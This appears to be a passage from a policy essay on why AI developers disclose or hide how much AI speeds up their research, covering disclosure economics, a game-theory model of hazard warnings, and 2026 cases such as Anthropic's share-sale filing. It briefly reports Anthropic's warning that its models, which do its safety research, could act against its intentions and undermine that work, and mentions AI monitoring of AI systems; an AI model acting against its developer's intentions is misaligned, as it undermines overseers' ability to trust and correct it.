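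Grossman's apple example helps readers interpret vague numbers if they know whether the speaker wants the number to seem high or low. An investor who hears that the speedup is "at least 1.5" should assume it is 1.5. A developer may prefer to look slow to regulators. A regulator who hears "less than 2" should therefore assume just under 2, because a developer at 1.3 could have said "less than 1.5". On this reading, Anthropic's public statement in August would have matched its private estimate. Complete silence is harder to interpret when investors and regulators are both listening, because the developer could be hiding either a small speedup that would disappoint investors or a large one that would alarm regulators.

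### Evidence from ordinary industries

Testing whether proprietary costs cause silence is difficult because companies with valuable secrets differ from other companies in many other ways. Several studies get around this by using changes in American law that raised these costs for some companies before others. One such change is the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which state courts adopted at different times. It lets a court stop an employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably involve the old employer's trade secrets. In Asian Scientist's *Deciding How Much To Disclose*, Zhang, who worked on one of these studies, explains that rivals who can no longer get a company's secrets by hiring its employees rely more on what it publishes. Each public disclosure therefore has a higher proprietary cost.

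Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, used this staggered adoption to study how companies reacted. According to Asian Scientist, their data covered more than 28,000 firm-years (one company in one year) from 1994 to 2010. Companies responded to the doctrine by revealing less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in volatile industries, in industries where new competitors threatened to enter, and among companies that relied less on outside finance. *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity* (2021) reports that annual reports also contained less proprietary information after the change. The affected companies' share prices moved more closely with the market, a sign that the prices reflected less information about each company.

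Some disclosure increased, however. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* finds that managers forecast earnings more often and further ahead after their state recognised the doctrine. The increase was larger at companies that did more research or faced more competition. *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) finds a similar split using a different law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which states also passed at different times. Companies that began to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information but volunteered more information of other kinds.

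An earnings forecast resembles a headline figure because investors learn how well the company expects to do, but rivals don't learn how it will do it. If AI developers behave like these companies, competition should make them guard their methods and evidence while still publishing headline figures. Similarly, Smith notes that companies often redact the contracts they have to file with the US securities regulator, and that executives on conference calls sometimes refuse to give amounts, locations or dates.

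These studies show whether companies disclose more or less when disclosure becomes more harmful to them, but they are a poor guide to how much an AI developer would conceal. A customer's name is a much less valuable secret than a method that doubles the pace of research. Two of the patterns that Li and colleagues found also have opposite implications for AI developers. Strong competition should make them more secretive, but their need for enormous sums from outside investors should make them more open. Many leading developers are also in California, where courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Rivals there can learn a good deal by hiring one another's researchers, so a public document may add less to what they can already find out.

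Companies in general also publish more bad news than the simple models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found that a substantial share of managers' earnings forecasts were negative surprises. Their model can explain this by letting the cost of disclosure differ between companies, since a company with a low cost may disclose even disappointing news. They estimated that the cost was high on average and varied widely. Smith mentions other possible motives, including fear of lawsuits and wanting to be known as forthcoming, which are missing from models in which managers care only about the current share price. Anthropic's August risk report is hard to explain without some such motive, because a company that cared only about its valuation would probably not have volunteered news of the lapse in its safeguards against biological weapons.

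## How disclosure changes what rivals do

Whether the fastest developer should hide or advertise its speedup depends largely on whether its rivals would work harder or give up if they knew about it. Economists who study patent and research races have found conditions under which each response makes sense.

### When news of progress discourages a rival

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, imagines two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that puts in more effort is more likely to make a breakthrough, but each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In the simplest version, each firm can see the other's progress. If the patent is worth 1, effort e costs e²/2 per unit of time and the firms care equally about present and future, Kocourek's equations give these levels of effort:

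| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has none | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Firm has one | 0.38 | 0.67 |

When a rival makes a breakthrough, a firm without one cuts its effort by about 30%, because it will now probably lose. If the firm already has a breakthrough of its own, it instead raises its effort by about 75%, because the two are now level and either could win at any moment.

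Firms usually can't see each other's progress, so Kocourek also considers what happens when they can prove a breakthrough without giving away any technique, as Samsung did when it published a video of its folding phone. The proof would discourage a rival that is behind but make one that is level work harder, so a firm has to guess which its rival is. Kocourek finds that firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only if the research is hard, because the rival probably hasn't made one yet and won't soon. If the research is easy, firms never reveal a breakthrough. If the difficulty is in between, each firm would like to reveal its breakthrough but prefers to wait for the other to go first.

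According to Ding, two papers from 2026 develop this argument. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show both that a goal is feasible and that the firm that reaches them has widened its lead. Learning that the goal is feasible should encourage a rival to pursue it, while the wider lead should discourage the rival. Firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

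Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that drug companies invested less in an area of medicine after a strong competitor disclosed that it was starting an early trial there, and more after a weak competitor did.

### When it helps a rival

Disclosure can also give rivals useful information. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models a company that wants to convince outsiders that its research is promising, but every signal it can send also contains information directly useful to competitors. The more convincing the signal is, the less the company's private knowledge is worth. This loss occurs even if competitors were already working as hard as they could, because they now have better information.

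Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, considers a leader that has finished the first stage of a project and a follower that has not. If the leader publishes its result, the follower learns that the leader is committed to the project and may quit. But the follower can also use the published result to close part of the gap.

Gill finds that a leading firm may publish promising results and keep very good ones secret when its rival, the follower, can learn a good deal from disclosure, competition between the finished products is weak, and development costs are moderate. For example, suppose results range from 0 to 1, completing the project costs 0.6, and each firm earns 80% as much if both complete it as it would alone. Under Gill's formulas, the follower should continue with a result of at least 0.2 if the leader has quit, but needs at least 0.5 if the leader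 is continuing. Suppose also that the follower's own result is 0.3 and that it can close half the gap between its result and a better published one. If the leader publishes a result of 0.6, the follower improves to 0.45 and quits. If the leader publishes 0.9, the follower improves to 0.6 and stays in. If development is cheap, no announcement would make the follower quit, so the leader publishes nothing.

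*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models a race in which firms can either work directly on the final product or first look for a technology that would help them finish it sooner. AI tools that speed up research resemble that technology. A firm that finds the technology can disclose it or hide it, and very large rewards for winning can lead the firm to hide it.

Leakage is mainly a danger when a developer reveals its method, but a headline figure can still affect how hard a rival tries. Whether the rival tries harder or eases off depends mainly on whether it can still contest the lead. Learning that the leader is further ahead makes catching up more urgent for a rival that can, while one that can't would be wasting further effort. The line between these two cases isn't sharp, because the discouraged firm in Kocourek's example still has some chance of winning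 and still puts in some effort.

Models of patent races probably overstate how discouraging it is for an AI developer to fall behind. In those models, the race ends when one firm wins, and the loser gets nothing. Kocourek mentions a 2004 model by Hörner in which the race never ends and a firm earns money for as long as it leads. That is closer to the market for AI models, where a developer that loses customers can win them back within months.

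### Ding's model of warnings and pursuit

Ding's model concerns rivals that can still catch up. Laboratory A tests its AI system and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers. If so, it can warn the public or stay silent. Laboratory B sees what A does and either keeps its planned pace or speeds up its own research. Ding uses the term "pursuit" for speeding up in response to a warning.

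A also knows whether it has reached an important technical milestone, and B does not. Ding calls a laboratory that has reached the milestone "advanced". Dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced laboratories, so a warning about danger is also evidence that the laboratory is advanced.

A gains b from issuing a warning, because defenders can then fix the vulnerable software and prevent an accident that would hurt A too. b also includes any reward for warnings. Issuing the warning takes work, such as checking the evidence and removing details that attackers could use, which lowers A's payoff by k. k is equally likely to be any value from 0 to C. If B accelerates, A loses K_H when A is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, when A is not, because an advanced laboratory has a larger lead to lose. A's payoff from a warning is therefore b − k, minus K_H or K_L if B accelerates.

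By accelerating, B gains v_H if A is advanced and a smaller amount, v_L, if it is not. Acceleration costs B an amount c, plus a further h once a warning has confirmed the hazard, because B could suffer in an accident too. After a warning, B accelerates if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is at least

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

For example, if v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 2, then u is 0.4. Ding also assumes that B would keep to its planned pace if it had no news.

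Suppose that 60% of laboratories with dangerous evidence are advanced (Ding's q = 0.6), K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 4 and b = 1.5. If B never accelerated, both types of laboratory would warn equally often, so B would believe that 60% of those that warn are advanced. That is above 40%, so B would want to accelerate. But if B always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain at most 1.5, so only less advanced laboratories would warn, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

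The solution is for B to accelerate after some warnings, with a probability x. A laboratory then warns if its cost k is less than b minus its expected loss. A share (b − 2x)/4 of advanced laboratories and (b − x)/4 of the others do so. B is willing to accelerate only some of the time if it does equally well either way, so its belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced must be exactly 0.4:

0.6(b − 2x) / (0.6(b − 2x) + 0.4(b − x)) = 0.4

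This gives x = b/2.8. The table shows the outcome for two values of b.

| | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with dangerous evidence that warn | 7% | 11% |
| Other laboratories with dangerous evidence that warn | 16% | 24% |
| B's belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that B accelerates after a warning | 36% | 54% |
| Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | 107 | 161 |
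| Accelerations per 1,000 dangerous findings | 38 | 86 |

Advanced laboratories warn less than half as often as the others, although their evidence is just as good. B allows for this, so when a laboratory warns, B puts the chance that it is advanced at 40% instead of 60%.

At b = 1, a second outcome is possible, in which nobody warns. If B treated any warning as proof that A was advanced, B would accelerate after every warning, and even a less advanced laboratory would lose at least as much as it gained by warning. Ding considers this outcome implausible because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning, so B should guess that an unexpected warning came from one of them.

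### How a subsidy can increase both warnings and racing

Suppose a government pays 0.5 for every warning, which raises b from 1 to 1.5. Warnings increase by half, but accelerations more than double. If B still accelerated after only 36% of warnings, the payment would lead so many advanced laboratories to issue warnings that B's belief would rise to about 51%. It would then be worth accelerating after every warning. B therefore accelerates more often, which deters some advanced laboratories from issuing warnings until B's belief falls back to 40%.

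An official who checked the published warnings would find them as accurate as before and from the same mix of laboratories, so the official could easily miss the extra racing. The belief stays at exactly 40% only because B has a single threshold. Ding shows that if rivals differ in how much acceleration costs them, the belief rises a little with the subsidy, but warnings and pursuit still rise together.

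The subsidy may still be worth paying. Without one, a laboratory that cares only about preventing accidents warns only when it expects the warning to prevent more harm than the pursuit would cause. Ding therefore finds that unsubsidised warnings lower the risk of an accident. A moderate subsidy can lower it further if laboratories themselves bear little of the harm from an accident, but a large subsidy can leave the risk higher than if warnings were impossible. Bobtcheff's *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* also finds that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best when firms choose their own policies, though in a setting where they compete to invest first in a risky project.

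Ding's other option is a confidential channel to defenders that B can't observe. Suppose it reaches fewer defenders, so a report through it is worth 1.3 to A instead of 1.5. About half of the advanced laboratories that report would then do so confidentially. B would accelerate after only 10% of public warnings, because advanced laboratories would stop issuing them if B accelerated more often. For every 1,000 dangerous findings, there would be 335 reports and 23 accelerations, compared with 161 and 86 when all warnings are public. These gains depend on B not learning of the confidential reports.

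### If the disclosure is a speedup figure

The model covers hazard warnings from one laboratory, A, to one rival, B, which makes a single decision. With several rivals, a warning might provoke all of them to accelerate, or each might hold back because it expects the others to take the prize. If the game continued after B's decision, A could respond to B's acceleration by accelerating too, or could build a reputation that changed how B interpreted A's next warning.

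A speedup figure also differs from a hazard warning. If A publishes a credible figure, B knows whether A is advanced and accelerates whenever the figure is high enough. The figure doesn't confirm a specific hazard, so B no longer counts h against accelerating, and in the example u falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Nobody can fix software in response to a speedup, so A benefits from publishing only if investors, recruits, regulators or others value the information. If that benefit is 1.5 and an advanced A loses 2 when B accelerates, A won't publish.

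The effect on real rivals is probably weaker. A range as wide as METR's for Anthropic will change a rival's mind only a little. Other developers use similar tools and have their own experience, so a developer that believes its own speedup is 2 learns little when a competitor reports the same. Ding's assumption that B has a slower plan to fall back on is also doubtful in AI, because a rival that already uses every chip and researcher it can afford may be unable to speed up even if it wants to.

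Rivals can tell from a speedup figure whether the lead will grow. Suppose A is half a year ahead and makes two years' worth of progress each year, while B makes one. After a year, A will be a year and a half ahead, measured at B's pace. If B learns this early, it has good reason to seek its own speedup while it still can. B may instead give up, or try to stop A by means other than research, if it learns only when A is ten years ahead. Rivals may therefore try harder to catch up when they learn of a moderate speedup than when they learn of an enormous one, and a developer that expects its speedup to keep growing has most reason to hide it at the start.

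### Mythos Preview

The closest real case to Ding's warning is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, an unreleased AI system, on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the system had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could fix their software, and did not plan to make it generally available. Unlike A in the model, Anthropic also published benchmark scores, so rivals could see much of its progress directly.

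Rivals could still contest Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

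OpenAI did act soon afterwards, releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security specialists on April 14. Willison (2026) called the release OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of an existing model, adapted for security work and with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the release as an expansion of a program that began in February. Ding warns against counting wider access for defenders as pursuit, because a company can widen access without speeding up its research.

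OpenAI had clearly decided to push ahead with GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos, although the timing of the release makes it look more like pursuit. OpenAI released the model on April 23, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement and, as Fortune (2026) noted, only six weeks after GPT-5.4. However, it had reportedly finished pretraining, the first main stage of training, before Anthropic said anything about Mythos. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told staff to expect the model, codenamed "Spud", within a few weeks. OpenAI was also closing its video app Sora, a closure that Oreskovic (2026) reported on March 25, to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. OpenAI could still have brought the release forward by some days in response to Mythos.

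By June 22, OpenAI had an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivaled Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The comparison relied on a score from CyberGym, a test that Epoch AI considers too close to solved to distinguish the best models. OpenAI may have closed much of the gap in the eleven weeks after the April 7 announcement, but it might have done so anyway. Checking whether the announcement made a difference would require comparing OpenAI's earlier plans with what it did afterwards.

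### The Navier–Stokes rumor

A case from September is clearer, because OpenAI itself said that rumors about other people's work had prompted it to act. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on September 1 the company heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. It had been training a new internal model since August 28. "Inspired by these rumors" and by the model's impressive performance, it set AI agents to work on all the remaining Millennium problems. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, the agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down.

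The rumor was partly wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. So OpenAI, by its own account, launched a large effort in response to an unverified report that contained no method, before Alpöge and Buckmaster had published anything.

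The rumor seems to have encouraged OpenAI, probably because it suggested that current methods could solve the problems. The milestones that Shao, Wu and Zhang study can encourage rivals in the same way. In a patent race, by contrast, news that somebody had already won would have ended OpenAI's interest. A credible report that some developer had reached a speedup of 3 could also encourage rivals, even if they could not tell how the developer had done it.

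People involved dispute how much OpenAI knew. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI already had a team working on the problem and that it focused on a particular version after learning of the pair's work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the proof. If Buckmaster is right, the news redirected an existing effort and may have leaked information that helped OpenAI choose an approach. On either account, OpenAI changed what it was doing within days.

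A developer that already has a model and chips only has to point its agents at new problems. One group that found a proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. Matching another developer's speedup would be harder, because a rival would have to build better research tools and change how its staff worked before it gained anything.

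## What investors, recruits and regulators are told

A developer that tells its rivals nothing still has to raise money, hire researchers and satisfy regulators. It may be tempted to exaggerate the speedup to investors, recruits and customers, who tend to reward a large one, while understating it to regulators and in assessments under its own safety policy, where a small one is an advantage.

### Why a speedup is mixed news for investors

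A developer that reports a large speedup gives investors reason to expect a lead over its rivals. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so investors need to believe that the models will keep improving quickly.

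A speedup also brings new dangers. Anthropic spent about 94 pages of its S-1 filing on risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that models acting against its intentions could undermine that work. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning that a flaw in current models could pass to their successors and compound with each version.

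Faster research may not raise profits. In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) points out that acceleration may bring safety constraints that delay sales. Faster research may also lower the price of using AI models, in which case customers would get much of the benefit.

### What a company selling shares must disclose

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff review the statement but do not vouch for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

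The threat of lawsuits does more to keep companies honest. Section 11 of the Act lets buyers sue if the company made an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed so the rest would not mislead them. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect. Even a modest chance of a very large speedup could therefore be material to a company whose business plan depends on one. SEC rules also require companies to describe their main risks in a "risk factors" section and to disclose any known trends likely to affect their results.

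No SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose how much AI speeds up their research, and companies have no general duty to publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against fraud in share trading, though they can sue over half-truths. A publicly traded developer therefore faces less risk of such a suit if it never mentions its speedup than if it boasts about it and leaves out the caveats.

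A speedup figure is also partly an opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), an honest opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that would surprise a reasonable investor. A developer that told investors AI made its research 3 times as fast would take a legal risk by hiding an internal study that found it was only 1.3 times as fast.

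### Anthropic's changing risk factor

Anthropic rewrote its warning about acceleration twice in about two weeks. Zinner (2026) compares the versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On October 26 the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10 it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

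A likely reason for some of these edits is *In re Alphabet* (2021), in which the federal appeals court for California and nearby states ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted to remove "may" from any statement about something the company's own staff believed had already happened.

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace. Anthropic said its November determination was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model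 and the other is about where the company's research is going.

It makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for them would take its precautions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and forecasts were among the material it had removed from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

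The determination came five days after METR wrote that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 eight days after the determination, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Too much else affected that price for it to show how investors weighed the news, but the admission did not stop the sale. Fear of liability may have prompted the candid statement about the threshold, but investors still did not get a figure for the speedup.

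### OpenAI's dates for automated researchers

Outside securities filings, companies can choose what to measure and when to announce it. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

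On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, an automated research intern (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is plausible because AI agents now often finish software tasks of that length, but it rests on the company's own measurements against a target it set for itself.

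Meeting the target is also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI itself said, though not in the headline, that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments, and that people still set the research priorities.

Announcing a date was still more informative than calling OpenAI's research "transformed", because the public could have seen the company miss the date. The 2028 target will be a better test if OpenAI says beforehand what would count as missing it.

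### Anthropic's productivity figures

Anthropic published its essay on AI building itself on June 4, 2026, three days after submitting a confidential draft of its registration statement. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public while calling for an industrywide pause. Anthropic said its aim was to "socialize the concept" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). In *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, a Constellation Research analyst called such writing "marketing gold".

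Both descriptions may be accurate. A warning that Claude may soon build its own successor alerts citizens to a danger, but it also advertises Claude's skill at software to customers and the power of Anthropic's research tools to recruits. The essay's figures on code deserve as much scepticism as those in any advertisement, even if everyone who wrote the essay was sincere.

In February, sixteen staff surveyed for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card estimated how much AI had multiplied their own productivity. Their answers ranged from 1.3 times to 8 times, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. That month Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that coding models sped up Anthropic's work as a whole by perhaps 15% to 20%. The table shows the staff estimates beside the speedup that Redwood Research's model would imply if staff really did everything that much faster.

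| 2026 | Staff estimate of own productivity | Implied speedup | Company's estimate of the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| April | 4 | about 1.75 | Below 2 |
| September and October | 12 | 2.9 | 1.5 or more |

In Redwood's model, Amodei's February estimate would require staff to work only about 1.5 times faster, and a speedup of 1.5 would require them to work about 2.8 times faster. The staff answers are well above both. The gap was larger in the autumn, although "1.5 or more" could mean a higher figure and the October number came from informal polls.

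Several things probably inflate the survey answers. People who have just received a new model think of the tasks it sped up, and may forget the ones that now hold them up. Staff at an AI company tend to believe in its product, and many own shares in it. After criticism of its April figure, Anthropic responded by publishing more about the survey in its next system card, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely.

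Anthropic's April survey figure was a fourfold productivity gain. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold, while Redwood thought a little over fivefold would be enough. A fourfold gain is therefore far from the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy under the company's own estimate, but close to it under Redwood's. A company can use the same survey to impress customers with a high productivity figure and to reassure regulators by estimating that a much larger gain is needed to double progress.

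### Hiring and what staff take with them

Claims about speedups matter in hiring because researchers want to work where they can get the most done. A very large claim could also put them off, if they conclude that AI will soon do the work they hoped to do themselves. Developers value these researchers highly. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

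California law voids almost all noncompete agreements, so a researcher can leave one AI developer and immediately join another. Trade secret law forbids the researcher from taking confidential files or using secret methods, but they still remember which experiments failed, which bottlenecks mattered and how the team divided work between people and AI agents. Courts struggle to separate this knowledge from trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied.

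A redaction protects a method only until someone who knows it changes jobs. Headline speedup figures are even harder to keep secret, since a candidate can reveal one in a single sentence at an interview. A company can limit these leaks by giving each researcher only part of the information, though this slows down the company's own work. Rival developers, unlike the public, can learn about speedups by hiring researchers, so secrecy probably keeps the public uninformed for longer.

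### How thresholds reward a low estimate

A safety threshold gives a company a reason to report a speedup just below it, and the reason is stronger when crossing the threshold has more serious consequences. Under Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, the consequences would have been severe. According to Semafor, the company would stop training if a model reached certain capabilities, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Purnell reports in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that Anthropic will no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believes it lacks a significant lead. The change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24.

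The threshold for research acceleration now triggers milder requirements. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to keep records of critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

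These milder duties may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit in November that it had met the threshold. If admitting it had meant halting training just before the share sale, the people judging the evidence would have had far more reason to find it inconclusive. Regulators similarly encourage low estimates when they tie strict duties to a company's own estimate, though milder duties may produce honest reports that change little.

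A company chooses its own baseline, the pace it assumes it would have kept without AI, and could honestly defend several different ones. A higher baseline gives a lower speedup and leaves more room below the threshold.

Companies can also rewrite a threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the model seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed one even if it technically has not. He wants a much higher bar for changing the rules in response to a pending event. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Because breaking a promise in the framework can bring a penalty, companies have a reason to promise less or to define their thresholds loosely.

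### Staff who could correct the record

Employees who know the internal estimates could tell outsiders when a published estimate is misleading, but they may lose their jobs for it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

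The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who was right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. It isn't clear that the information had anything to do with speedups. Even if OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule fairly, other employees may now say less to evaluators because they can't be sure what they're allowed to share.

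American law protects some disclosures much better than others. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids retaliation against people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, and an SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or evaluators such as METR.

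Whistleblower protections cover few disclosures about AI speedup. An employee who believes the company gave investors a false speedup figure can go to the SEC, but one who simply thinks the public should know that AI has doubled the pace of research has no comparable protection, because fast research is neither illegal nor, by itself, a specific danger.

### How far to discount each claim

Overstating productivity gains helps a company attract recruits and customers, and vagueness brings little immediate penalty, so readers have the most reason to discount these claims. A reader can first ask whether the number measures code, tasks or the pace of AI progress. If it is a staff estimate, Redwood's conversion gives a rough upper limit on the speedup.

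Investors reward promises of growth, but the risk of lawsuits makes statements in a registration statement more reliable than those in an essay. Some statements within the filing deserve more trust than others. Companies add warnings freely because an unnecessary warning rarely gets them sued, so a statement that something "may" happen is weak evidence that it will. A change from "may" to "has" is much stronger evidence that it has happened.

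Companies are tempted to understate the speedup to regulators and when reporting under their own policies. A reader told only that a speedup is below a threshold should ask for the range, the baseline and the method of conversion. Claims that go against a company's interest deserve less skepticism, such as an admission to a regulator that it has crossed a threshold, or to investors that AI has helped less than expected. Anthropic's November determination is harder to judge this way, because it gave investors reason to expect faster progress but also committed the company to new duties.

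## Does openness about speedups fuel or slow a race?

People who want AI development to slow down disagree about whether developers should publish how much AI speeds up their research. Some expect publication to make rivals hurry and neglect safety, while others think secrecy is more likely to have that effect. Both arguments depend on several steps, each open to doubt.

### The case against openness

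The case against openness is that when a developer reports a large speedup, its rivals learn that they are behind, speed up their own research and cut back on safety to save time, which makes a disaster more likely.

Rivals may not learn much from a developer disclosing its speedup, though, because they use similar tools and can see how fast the developer's released models improve. They would learn more if the developer keeps its best models internal, because outsiders then see the improvement only months later.

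Rivals who learn they are behind may be unable to go faster, or may choose to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), find that competition can push firms to deploy AI too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting makes more sense for releasing a product than for research, where a developer that pauses falls further behind every month.

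*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the claim that rivals cut safety. Players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so than if the rival had acted safely, while their own previous choice had no clear effect. Rivals who see only a published speedup figure learn that a competitor is moving fast, but not what precautions it takes. Unlike the players, real developers also risk lawsuits and lost customers if they are careless.

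### The case for openness

Defenders of openness argue that rivals who can't see a competitor's progress assume the worst. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give the example of long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. But by 1965 it had built more than 1,000, so most of the buildup came after it learned this.

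Ignorance can also make rivals complacent. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the US government underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave its own program low priority until the Soviets publicly launched Sputnik in 1957. Secrecy is more likely to alarm rivals who already suspect a large speedup, while publication is more likely to alarm those who don't.

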